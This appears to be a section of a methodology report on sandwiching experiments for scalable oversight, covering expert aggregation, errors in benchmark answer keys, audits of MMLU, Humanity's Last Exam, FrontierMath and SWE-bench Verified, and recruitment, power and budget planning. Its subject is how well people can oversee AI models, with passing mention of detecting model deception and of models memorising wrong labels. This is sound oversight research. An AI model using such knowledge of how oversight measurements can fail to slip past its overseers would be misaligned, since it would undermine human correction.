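The 71% agreement rate also gives a rough estimate of the experts' accuracy. If one piece of work in every pair was better and the experts made independent mistakes, each would choose the better piece about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time, but each label would take more than three hours of expert time. If the experts instead disagreed because some valued brevity and others thoroughness, the vote would only show which piece was more popular, even with a larger panel.

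### Combining expert judgments

A majority vote works well when the experts are about equally good and make different mistakes. When one expert knows much more than the others, the vote can be less accurate than that expert alone. Suppose a contract lawyer and two lawyers from other fields answer two-option questions about contracts. The contract lawyer is right 90% of the time, and the others are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

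In adjudication, the experts answer separately, then another specialist settles each disagreement by reading their reasons instead of counting votes. This suits a small answer key, where a few hours of a specialist's time can settle every dispute. The adjudicator shouldn't know what the model or the overseers answered, nor which expert gave which reason, because the adjudicator could easily defer to a senior expert. It also helps to keep and publish the original answers, because readers can't tell from the final labels alone which questions everyone found easy and which divided the panel.

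The Dawid-Skene model (1979) is a statistical alternative for larger sets of questions. It estimates each expert's reliability and the correct answers at the same time. The procedure starts from the majority answers and counts how often each expert agrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to experts who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

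Suppose the method has correctly estimated the three lawyers' accuracies, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The contract lawyer thinks a clause is valid and the other two think it is void. The odds that it is valid are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A majority vote would have labelled the clause void. With these weights the contract lawyer wins every disagreement, and the combined answers are right 90% of the time.

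It may seem odd that anyone could estimate these accuracies without an answer key. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. For two people with independent errors and accuracies p and q on two-option questions,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The contract lawyer agrees with each of the other two on 58% of the questions, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the contract lawyer and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Solving the three equations gives 2p − 1 = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8 for the contract lawyer, which means an accuracy of 90%. The full model estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, so it can account for a cautious lawyer who rarely misses a void clause but calls many valid ones void.

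This method needs a lot of data. On 100 questions, luck alone shifts each agreement rate by about 5 percentage points, so researchers can't reliably tell 58% from 52%. Most sandwiching experiments are too small for the method unless the experts also answer several hundred other questions of the same kind.

The method also fails if experts share mistakes. If the two lawyers from other fields believe the same common misconception about contracts, they will often agree with each other, and the method may treat the contract lawyer as the unreliable one. If the panel covers several fields, the contract lawyer may also be the weakest member on criminal law, and a single reliability estimate per person would average over both fields. Researchers would detect both problems if they included some questions whose answers they had established independently.

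### When the non-expert decides what is right

On some tasks, no expert can say what the correct result is without asking the overseer. Another commenter on Cotra's post gives the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what they want but not much about contracts, and the lawyer, who knows contract law, has to ask what the owner wants. In a sandwiching experiment, the owner would be the non-expert and the model would take the lawyer's place.

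The commenter argues that the expert in this comparison would be a business owner who is also an expert in contracts. Such an owner would usually get a much better contract than an ordinary owner working with a lawyer, and the commenter doubts that people have found a good way to close that gap in centuries of trying. On this view, a recruiter who uses an ordinary contract lawyer as the expert evaluator would set the reference too low or measure something else, because the lawyer could confirm that a clause is enforceable but not that this owner would want it.

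In their website study, Zhou and colleagues avoided this difficulty by telling users what to want. They had a language model turn information about real websites into detailed requirements for the users. Even the one person they hired worked from these assigned requirements, on ten cases.

This makes the result measurable, but it leaves out much of what makes the owner's position hard. Real customers often don't know what they want until they see some options, and a model can influence their choice by how it presents them. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system could build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal. Someone with a written list of requirements can catch the mistake by checking the list, but a real customer may come to accept it.

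Their design let users answer a question with "don't care" or "don't know", which would be useful in any study of this kind. "Don't care" means the user doesn't want to decide the matter, so an expert has nothing to correct. "Don't know" means the user doesn't understand the question, and a high share of these answers points to a skill gap that better explanations might reduce.

When participants have their own aims for a contract, researchers could split the evaluation between the owner and an expert. The owner writes down their aims before using the model. The expert later judges whether the contract achieves those aims and whether its clauses are valid, then explains in plain language what each important clause would do in practice. The owner then decides whether they still want each of those clauses. If they reject one they had accepted while working with the model, the researchers need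 to ask why. A simple change of mind shouldn't count as an error, but otherwise oversight has failed at that point, even if every lawyer on the panel considers the clause well drafted.

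## When the answer key is wrong

A panel of lawyers can agree on how to label every clause in a contract and still get some wrong. Experimenters score the overseers, the experts and the model against the same answer key, so a wrong label in the key can distort all three accuracies. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the model or the overseers share the key's errors.

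### Random errors

Take questions with two options, and let a be someone's true accuracy and e the share of gold labels that are wrong. If the wrong labels fall at random, the person earns a point for a right answer to a correctly labelled question, with probability a × (1 − e). They also earn one for a wrong answer to a wrongly labelled question, with probability (1 − a) × e. Adding these gives

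observed accuracy = a + e − 2ae

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 58% and one of 80% as 74%, so a 20-point gain shrinks to 16 points. Every difference between two accuracies is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The better group still scores higher on average, but the researchers need about 70% more answers to detect the 16-point difference with the same confidence.

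With four options, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label. If the wrong answer and the wrong label are each equally likely to be any of the three incorrect options, the formula becomes a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e / 3. The same two accuracies then appear as 55.3% and 72.7%, and the gain appears as 17.3 points.

The share of the gap closed can survive random errors. Suppose overseers are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with the model, and experts are always right. The true share is 20/40, or 0.50. Scored against the flawed two-option key, the experts get 90%:

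(74 − 58) / (90 − 58) = 16 / 32 = 0.50

The factor 1 − 2e cancels because it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally. But if the researchers assume that experts would score 100% instead of testing them, the result is 16/42, or about 0.38. Researchers can therefore understate a study's success if they don't measure the expert score with the same answer key.

Researchers who know the error rate can reverse the formula:

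true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the answer key's error rate, e, is 10%, an observed accuracy of 74% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80%. If researchers know only that e is between 5% and 15%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 84%.

### Errors that the key shares with the model

Experts and models often learn from the same sources, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and the key has 15 wrong labels, all on questions the model also gets wrong. The experts who wrote the key and the model might have learned from the same outdated textbook. Those 15 wrong answers match the key, so the model scores 90, and so does an overseer who accepts all its answers.

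A more careful overseer rejects 10 of the model's 25 wrong answers and none of its right ones, and ends up with 85 answers that are actually correct. If those ten rejections are typical of the 25, the overseer loses a point on each of the six that fall on wrongly labelled questions and gains a point on each of the other four. The careful overseer therefore scores 88 against the answer key, two points below the overseer who checked nothing.

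If a share s of the model's mistakes also appear in the answer key, an overseer who corrects n of the model's mistakes is scored n × (1 − 2s) points higher than someone who accepts every model answer. When s is above one half, the overseer gets the lower score despite having corrected real mistakes.

The faulty key also distorts the share of the gap closed. If overseers score 55 alone, mostly by guessing, deferring would truly close (75 − 55) / (100 − 55), or 44%, of the gap between them and perfect experts. Against this key, deferring overseers score 90 and perfect experts only 85, so deference appears to close (90 − 55) / (85 − 55), or 117%. A share above 100% can have other causes, such as weak experts, but it is a good reason to check the labels.

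Real benchmarks show signs of such overlap. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in MMLU and compared how models scored on sound and flawed questions. Models usually matched the key less often on the flawed questions. In professional law and formal logic, however, some matched it at least as often, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence that the models had memorised the wrong answers. Another possible explanation for the law result is that many of the questions are based on United States law without specifying it, so a model that assumes United States law can match the key without having seen it.

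The evidence of memorisation is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software repairs. A model's repair must pass hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model mentioned in its written reasoning that this parameter might have been added around a particular release of the software, then included it. An overseer judging from the task description alone could reasonably have called the parameter unnecessary, which would have been a mistake according to the key.

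### Errors that the key shares with laypeople

A key can also contain popular misconceptions, particularly if its writers were not specialists. Suppose ten of the 100 labels repeat common false beliefs about medicines. If the model is right on 90 questions, including those ten, it scores 80 because its correct answers to those ten are marked wrong.

Laypeople working alone choose the misconception on all ten questions where the key is wrong and get 50 of the other 90 right, so they score 60 but are right on only 50. With the model's help, they get 70 of the other 90 right and give up eight of the ten misconceptions for the correct answer. They are now right on 78 but score 72, because the key counts those eight answers as wrong and the two remaining misconceptions as right. Their score rises by only 12 points, although they answer 28 more questions correctly.

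The individual conversations would be even more misleading. A researcher looking for deception might count how often participants talked to the model and then abandoned a first answer that the key marked correct. That count would include the eight misconceptions the model had corrected, and the researcher could mistake those corrections for evidence that the model is good at talking people out of the truth.

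A model that endorsed the ten misconceptions and answered everything else as before would score 90 instead of 80. Training on this key would reward the model for repeating what laypeople believe.

### Why hard questions have more wrong labels

Sandwiching experiments need questions that non-experts usually get wrong, but a wrong label is one reason why people seem to get a question wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in a large collection are wrong. Non-experts disagree with 80% of the wrong labels and 40% of the right ones. Among the questions they "miss", the share with wrong labels is

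(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.040 / 0.420 = 9.5%

Selecting these questions has nearly doubled the error rate. If the researchers then keep only those that the model also misses, and the model disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels and 25% of the right ones, the rate rises to about 27%. It will rise less if questions that are hard for people are also harder for the model, because the model will then miss more of the correctly labelled ones.

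Requiring experts to agree with the key has the opposite effect, lowering the share of wrong labels. Suppose experts agree with 10% of the wrong labels and 80% of the right ones. Keeping only the questions where non-experts disagree with the key and an expert agrees with it would lower that share from 9.5% to about 1.3%. GPQA's payments to question writers rewarded this combination, which is safer than rewarding difficulty alone.

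Stronger models make the problem worse, even when nobody filters the questions. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, label errors account for 14% of the apparent mistakes of a model with 75% true accuracy, 32% for a model with 90% accuracy, and 63% for one with 97%. An experimenter most wants to see whether overseers can catch the model on the questions it gets wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The organisers had contributors first try each question on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts (19%) reached human review.

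A small error rate among the submissions could have become a large one at this stage. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answers attached, and 95% of those got past the models compared with 19% of all attempts, about 15% of the questions reaching the reviewers would have had wrong answers (0.03 × 0.95 / 0.19). The 3% is invented, and contributors may have tried several versions of one question, but the error rate among the questions reviewed could have been high even if contributors were careful.

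The reviewers could not have removed all these errors. They had graduate degrees in their fields, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors also had a reason to get questions past the models, because the organisers offered co-authorship of the paper and $500,000 in prizes.

Recchia and colleagues found a similar contrast in their datasets of flawed reasoning. Experts rejected nearly a third of the medical exam samples, which the team had selected adversarially, but only 14 of 396 samples based on GPQA Diamond (4%). Specialists had already checked the GPQA questions, so the adversarial selection may explain only part of the difference.

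### What audits have found

Several teams have rechecked the answers in well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports one of the largest corrections, made to a set of advanced mathematics problems. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the benchmark's organisers then reviewed a similar subset themselves.

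| Benchmark | Questions checked | How | Flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700, with 100 drawn at random from each subject | 14 annotators, using original sources where they could find them | 6.5 (estimate for the whole set) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 321 without images | AI literature search and independent specialists | About 29 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | A subset | Several experts, with replies from the question writers | About 18 |
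| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | 300 | Experts, with replies from the question writers | 15.4 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 (calculated) | AI-assisted review, then human review | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | At least six software engineers each | 59.4 |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which benchmark is worst.

In the MMLU audit, a question counted as flawed if it or its options were unclear, if it had no correct option or more than one, or if the label was wrong. The overall rate was 6.5%, but in virology 57% of the questions were flawed and about a third had the wrong label. A sandwiching experiment that drew its medical questions from the virology set would have had a much less accurate answer key than one that drew from MMLU as a whole. Three annotators checked each other's work in the five subjects with many errors,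 and their agreement on whether a question was flawed ranged from a kappa of 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

Wrong labels affect the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, whose 90% estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU doesn't account for them. If 6.5% of the labels were wrong at random, experts who were truly 90% accurate would score about 84%, and the participants would have closed 67% of the gap to the experts instead of 55%. This correction is probably too large, because many of the flawed questions in that 6.5% were merely unclear. If only half of the flawed questions had wrong labels, the participants would have closed about 61% of the gap.

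Gema and colleagues also report that errors changed the ranking of models, but some of their comparisons are doubtful. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all questions and 93% on the sound ones, which is plausible when more than half the questions are flawed. On human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing flawed questions could cause this drop only if at least 84% of the questions were flawed, a much higher share than in virology. The 91% came from a separate evaluation project, so differences in prompting or scoring are a more likely cause.

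The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam shows how much the measured error rate depends on the auditor's criteria. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports FutureHouse's finding that about 29% of the answers in those subjects were incorrect or misleading. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

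Phan and colleagues found 18% on their subset, but say it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question. They describe a reviewer who knew of a decades-old paper confirming an answer that others had doubted. Some questions also rest on a contributor's own experiments, so a literature search can't settle them. These are fair objections to the higher figure, but even 18% would be a serious problem for a sandwiching experiment.

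Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, roughly a quarter of the questions must have had such an error. That is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the organisers' 15.4%, although FutureHouse looked only at chemistry and biology.

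FrontierMath is a useful comparison because its answers are mathematical, so differences in values or clinical judgment can't explain its errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By 12 June, after human review, Epoch AI had corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12. The research-level problems in Tier 4 didn't have a higher error rate than the rest (19 of 50, against 128 of 300), so difficulty alone doesn't determine the error rate.

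The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified needs the most care because it covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were the ones its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 of those were flawed, which is 16% of all 500 tasks. The true rate is at least that high, because nobody audited the other 362.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Three experts had independently reviewed every task before the benchmark came out in 2024, but these problems remained.

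### Repairing a key

To compare the remedies, suppose a study has 500 two-option questions, 25 of them mislabeled at random. Overseers with the model answer 80% of the questions correctly but score 77% against the labels, with 115 answers marked wrong. Specialists answer 90% correctly and need half an hour per question.

| Remedy | Specialists' time | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists answer every question blind | 500 hours | Their own slips look like label errors |
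| Two specialists check only the questions that overseers missed | 115 hours | Every correction raises the overseers' score |
| The same, plus a random sample of 100 questions | About 190 hours | Much less, but most of the other labels remain unchecked |
| After blind answers, specialists see the key's reasoning and may revise | About 115 hours more | Draws specialists towards the key |
| Results for verified questions only | None beyond the checking | Favours easy questions and subjects with clear answers |

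#### Blind re-answering

In blind re-answering, new specialists answer the questions without seeing the key, the model's output or the overseers' answers. A single specialist would disagree with the key on about 70 of the 500 questions. Only 22 or 23 of those disagreements would be errors in the key, and the rest would be the specialist's own mistakes. Discarding every disputed question would remove about two good questions for each bad one, and the good ones lost would tend to be the hardest.

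If two specialists make independent mistakes, both would reject the label on only about 25 questions, and about 20 of those labels would be wrong. Requiring both to reject a label is much more efficient, but it misses five errors, as well as any error that both specialists share with the key.

#### Checking disputed questions and a random sample

Checking only the questions where overseers disagreed with the key saves money, but it can overstate their accuracy. In the example, this check finds 20 of the 25 wrong labels. It misses the other five because the overseers gave the same wrong answer as the key. After the corrections, the overseers appear to score 81%, but their true score is 80%.

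If participants are truly right 60% of the time without the model, their unaided score becomes 59.8%. The measured gain from using the model was 18 points with the original key, which was too low, and is now 21.2, which is too high, since the true gain is 20. With 15% of labels wrong at the start, the same procedure would produce a gain of 23.6 points.

OpenAI's audit has a more general form of this weakness. Reviewers looked at tasks that o3 often failed, where they could find tests that reject correct repairs. Tests that accept wrong repairs would mostly be among the tasks that o3 passed, which the reviewers didn't examine.

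Adding a random sample means that some of the agreed questions get checked too. A sample of 100 can't measure a small error rate precisely, because five errors would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. It is much better at revealing when the key and the model share many errors. In the earlier example, where 15 of the 90 answers that earned the model a point were wrong, checking 77 agreed questions would turn up about 13 errors on average. Researchers should also treat a question as disputed if the unaided participants, the experts or the model disagreed with the key, so that the corrections don't all favour one group.

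#### Using models to find errors

Models can reduce the cost of an audit, but their usefulness has depended heavily on the model. Of the methods Gema and colleagues tried in 2024, the best at catching errors gave Claude 3 Opus relevant passages to read. It caught 84% of the flawed MMLU questions but flagged so many sound ones that its F1 score was only 0.28. The FrontierMath review two years later was far more productive. OpenAI has since used a pipeline based on model attempts and records of their failures to look for flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

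A review that checks only the items where a model disagrees with the answer key misses the errors they share. Suppose ten labels in 100 are wrong and the model agrees with four of them. Checking every disagreement fixes the other six, which makes the key more accurate, but the remaining errors are no longer random because they all raise the model's score.

Zhai and colleagues had leading models attempt each question eight times and gave the results to the people deciding which questions to accept. Some of the improvement in the models' scores could therefore have come from reviewers changing the answer key to match answers that several models happened to share. External specialists had also judged the questions, and internal experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk. A sandwiching experiment should at least exclude the model under test and its close relatives from checking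 the answer key.

#### Letting experts revise

A specialist who has misread a question will often notice the mistake after reading the key's reasoning. But a well-written explanation can also persuade a specialist to abandon a correct answer. The question writers for Humanity's Last Exam could reply to the auditors' objections, and they had prizes and authorship at stake. We can't tell how many of the withdrawn objections were mistaken and how many were correct but dropped because the question writer sounded confident.

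An adjudicator who doesn't know which answer is in the key would reduce this pressure. The disagreement rates before and after revision also give a reasonable range for the error rate.

A revision may also change the question itself. If only the label changes, researchers can rescore the answers they already have. If the wording changes, they have to drop the question or give the new version to new participants. This would have been expensive for a study built on Humanity's Last Exam, given how many of its questions Zhai and colleagues revised.

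#### Reporting on verified questions

After checking, researchers can report results for only the questions with confirmed labels, but these are unlikely to be typical. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could settle the answer objectively. They put questions from fields with more subjective conventions in the uncertain group. A study limited to verified questions could therefore reveal little about oversight in areas where experts find it hard to establish the truth, which may be where oversight is needed most.

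Verification can also distort the expert score. If the researchers keep only questions where both specialists' answers matched the key, those specialists score 100% on the verified set by construction. Using that score as E would understate the share of the gap closed, so the expert score has to come from specialists who took no part in the selection.

It is therefore better to publish results for both the full set of questions and the verified ones, and to report how many questions were dropped and why each one was. If the overseers beat deference by five points on the full set but not on the verified questions, their lead may have come from errors in the labels. It may also have come from harder questions that verification removed. Readers can check which only if the researchers also release the dropped questions.

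## Checking a recruitment plan before the study starts

A supervisor can find many recruitment mistakes by reading a proposal and looking up a few published scores. Suppose a team proposes to test whether laypeople can supervise a current AI model on legal questions. It would hire 40 online workers who report no legal training. With the model's help, each worker would answer 25 multiple-choice questions from public bar exams. Three law students would answer the same questions, and the team would treat their majority answer as correct. If the workers matched it on at least 80% of the questions, the team would conclude that laypeople can supervise the model.

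### Faults that need no data to find

The students may know less law than the model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 42 students and eight models wrote answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The pass mark was 15 out of 30. Only 15 students reached it, while the two best models scored 20.

Qualified people may still be a usable reference. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models met the admission threshold on Taiwan's bar exam, but even the strongest only approached the average score of admitted candidates. This comparison is rough because language models graded the answers. Published exam questions usually come with official answers, so the team doesn't need students to write the key, but to measure E it needs people who are more accurate than the model.

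The model may also have seen the questions in training. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) describes the bar exam, which people sit without books, as effectively open-book for models trained on large collections of legal text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) warns that leaked exam questions can inflate scores. If the model gets 97% of the questions right, a worker who answers 25 questions will see fewer than one mistake on average. Workers who accepted every answer would then easily pass the team's 80% target, provided the answer key is correct.

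The draft would have made more sense a few years ago. For the Prolific experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues could still use a bar-exam preparation book to assemble a set of law questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong a quarter of the time.

Disguising familiar questions may not be enough to fix this. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) turned established Indian contract cases into 60 anonymous stories without names, dates or places. GPT-5.2 still correctly answered all 20 questions on forming a contract, but only seven of ten that depended on a 2018 amendment and related developments. Questions about recent changes in the law therefore look more promising than disguised ones, although seven out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 93%. Recent changes also make the answer key harder to write, as when India's Supreme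 Court ruled in 2022 on whether the amendment applied to older contracts, then recalled that ruling in 2024.

Workers who say they have no legal training may still have the relevant knowledge, and a screening quiz would test for it. Applicants may also disagree about whether one university course counts as training.

The draft also has no unaided baseline. Reaching 80% with the model is a small gain if the workers would have scored 75% alone, but a large one if they would have scored 30%. Either way, they would have done worse than a person who always deferred to a model that was right 97% of the time.

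### The revised plan

| | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 40 online workers who report no legal training | 60 freelancers with degrees in other subjects who score near chance on a contract-law quiz |
| Questions | 25 from public bar exams | 300 unpublished two-option questions by practising contract lawyers |
| Model | A current frontier model | A model that is right on about 75% of these questions |
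| Answer key | Majority vote of three law students | The writers' answers, after a blind check by other lawyers |
| Expert accuracy | Not measured | Ten contract lawyers who wrote none of the questions |
| Unaided accuracy | Not measured | Each overseer answers some questions without the model |
| Test of success | 80% agreement with the students | Higher accuracy than the model's own |

The team may not have to use an old model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters' own language models, compared ten large models on legal tasks. The models scored between 67% and 78% on legal reasoning. Such results can help the team decide what kind of question to write, but the team still has to measure the model on its own questions.

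With or without the model, overseers get up to 20 minutes per question and may not search the web. They record their screens, as the freelancers in the Upwork study did. A recording won't show someone using a phone, but it makes cheating less convenient.

### A pilot that can end the study

The team starts with 120 questions and runs the model on them before paying anyone to answer, because this costs very little. If the model gets more than 85% right, the team changes the model or the questions immediately. Otherwise, ten contract lawyers answer 36 questions each, which gives three expert answers per question and should expose some faulty questions. Then 40 people from the overseers' pool answer 15 questions each without the model.

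Hagendorff and Fabi recommend a similar order, in which experts reach a set level of agreement before a small group of raters starts, and that group does well before full recruitment begins.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and the pilot should do this. The paper also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That sample would be wrong here because U has to describe the people who will serve as overseers.

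The team goes ahead only if the 95% confidence intervals for M − U and E − M both lie entirely above zero. Suppose the true accuracies are 55% for unaided overseers, 75% for the model and 90% for the lawyers. Under assumptions like those in the next part, the two differences have standard errors of about 5 points, and the pilot will succeed roughly 85% of the time. If the lawyers' true accuracy is no higher than the model's, the pilot will succeed at most about 2.5% of the time. Much of the uncertainty comes from the model's accuracy, which has a standard error of 4 points when measured on 120 questions.

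If overseers do too well alone, the team needs harder questions. If the lawyers don't clearly beat the model, the team needs a weaker model or better experts. Either change requires another pilot with new questions and new people. After two failed pilots, the team abandons the design, because with unlimited attempts a pilot would eventually succeed by luck. For the same reason, the team measures all three accuracies again in the main study instead of reusing the pilot's figures.

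Stopping recruitment once the results look stable is a weaker rule. *PICon* (2026), a study of AI agents that play human characters, recruited people in five waves, reaching cumulative totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63. It stopped when the averages looked stable from one total to the next. But 53 of the final 63 people were already in the previous total, so the last two averages would have been close even if both were imprecise.

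### How many people and how many questions

Suppose P people all answer the same Q questions. The variance of their mean accuracy is

variance = σ_P² / P + σ_Q² / Q + σ_R² / (P × Q)

Here σ_P is the standard deviation of people's true accuracies, and σ_Q is the standard deviation of accuracy across questions, which vary in difficulty. The residual, σ_R, covers luck and differences in which questions each person finds hard. The standard error is the square root of the total.

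The table assumes that people differ by 12 percentage points and questions by 20. With an average accuracy of about 60%, this leaves a residual of 43 points.

| People | Questions | Person term | Question term | Residual term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 36.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 10.1 |

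With four participants, the person term alone leaves a standard error of 12 / √4, or 6 points, however many questions they answer. The human baseline in *TASE* (2025), a test of language models in Chinese, English and Korean, has the same problem. Three native speakers of each language answered 200 questions. The researchers checked that these questions represented the full set of 1,000 well, but that doesn't show that three people represent other speakers. If speakers' scores also had a standard deviation of 12 points, the person term would leave a standard error of about 7 points, though native speakers may well differ less on simple language tasks.

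A study can also have too few questions. Liu and colleagues analysed verdicts from 369 people, but on only four detective stories. If the difficulty of such stories has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, average accuracy on four of them has a standard error of at least 10 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar stories.

Participants don't all have to answer every question. If each person gets a different selection, the person term is still divided by the number of people and the question term by the number of different questions, but the residual term is divided by the total number of answers. In the Prolific experiment, 192 people each answered four questions from a pool of 192. Under the same assumptions, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

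The 12-point spread comes from the ten people in the Upwork study who worked without a model. Luck on 48 questions would produce a spread of about 6 points on its own, and subtracting the variances leaves a true spread of about 10. But with only ten people, the observed spread is uncertain (a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 22 points), so 12 is a reasonable figure for planning.

People who saw the model's answers differed much less, by 4 to 6 points. *Confirmation bias* reports that, before that study, Recchia and colleagues estimated by simulation that 106 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between their two groups. Given the spread they found, they could have detected a difference of about 3 points on those 48 questions. Their failure to find a benefit is therefore stronger evidence against one than the original calculation suggests.

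In the revised plan, the main comparison is between overseers and the model. Suppose overseers accept 90% of the model's right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones. They will score 82.5%, or 7.5 points above the model. Their lead varies greatly between questions, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, because they can gain only where the model is wrong. If the 60 overseers differ by 6 points and each answers 40 of the 300 questions with the model, the variance is

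36 / 60 + 900 / 300 + 1,240 / 2,400 = 4.1

and the standard error is 2.0 points. For an 80% chance of detection, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the study could detect a lead of 5.7 points.

Recruiting 240 people to answer ten questions each would lower the standard error only to 1.9 points, while spreading the original 2,400 answers over 600 questions would lower it to 1.6. The team should therefore add questions before adding people, as long as it has dozens of overseers rather than four.

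### What cancels when people work in both conditions

Each overseer in the revised plan also answers 20 questions without the model. The team then subtracts each person's unaided accuracy from their accuracy with the model, which cancels anything that affects both equally, such as general reasoning or reading skill. The subtraction does not remove differences in how much people gain from the model.

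Suppose scores have a standard deviation across people of 12 points unaided and 6 points with the model, and the gain from using the model has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 30 people in each condition, differences between people would give the estimated average gain a standard error of 2.4 points. If all 60 people worked in both conditions, that would fall to 1.3 points.

Differences in question difficulty cancel out of the comparison only if the same questions appear in both conditions. In the revised plan, eight people answer each question with the model and four others answer it without. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, two random sets of 100 questions, like those in the 2022 trial, will typically differ in average difficulty by about 3 points, which can look like a benefit or a harm from the model. Using the same questions in both conditions does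 not remove the variation in how much the model helps on each question.

The team should mix aided and unaided questions in a random order for each person, so that learning and fatigue don't favour one condition. Having each person work in both conditions doesn't make the comparison with deference more precise, because deference involves no participant, so differences in ability between people don't cancel out.

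### What the study costs

Published pay rates give a rough budget. The totals below are calculated from base pay and leave out bonuses and platform fees.

| Study | People paid | Answers per person | Pay per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 | 1 | $4.50 | $1,800 |
| *Confirmation bias*, Prolific | 192 | 4 | £4.54 | £3,487 |
| *Confirmation bias*, Upwork | 106 | 48 | $17.50 | $89,040 |

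Participants recruited for a short session look much cheaper, but they also did much less work per answer. The Upwork freelancers researched each question for about 20 minutes. The typical Prolific participant spent 29 minutes on four questions, or about 7 minutes each, plus another 36 minutes on the tutorial and the reasoning tests.

At equal hourly pay, a small committed group is cheaper because fewer people need training. Suppose the team needs 3,600 answers at 20 minutes each, gives everyone an 18-minute tutorial and pays Liu and colleagues' rate of $18 an hour. Sixty people answering 60 questions each would cost about $22,000. Using 900 people answering four each would cost about $26,000, and the team would have to screen all 900. Hagendorff and Fabi also prefer a few well-chosen raters who each do a lot of work. But committed freelancers may demand more than $18 an hour, and some will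 leave. The first wave of the Upwork study was meant to have 70 people, and 67 finished.

Questions and lawyers are expensive. GPQA's budget works out at about $220 a question, including the people who tested it, and its specialists earned almost $100 an hour. Using these rates for questions and lawyers, and the Upwork rate for laypeople, the revised plan would cost:

| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
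| Writing and checking questions | $26,400 | $66,000 |
| Laypeople's answers | $10,500 | $63,000 |
| Lawyers' answers | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $48,900 | $149,000 |

If the pilot fails, the team can save the $149,000 or spend it on a better design. A team with only $20,000 would do better to study an information gap, by hiding a text from capable readers, than to run a weak study of legal skill.

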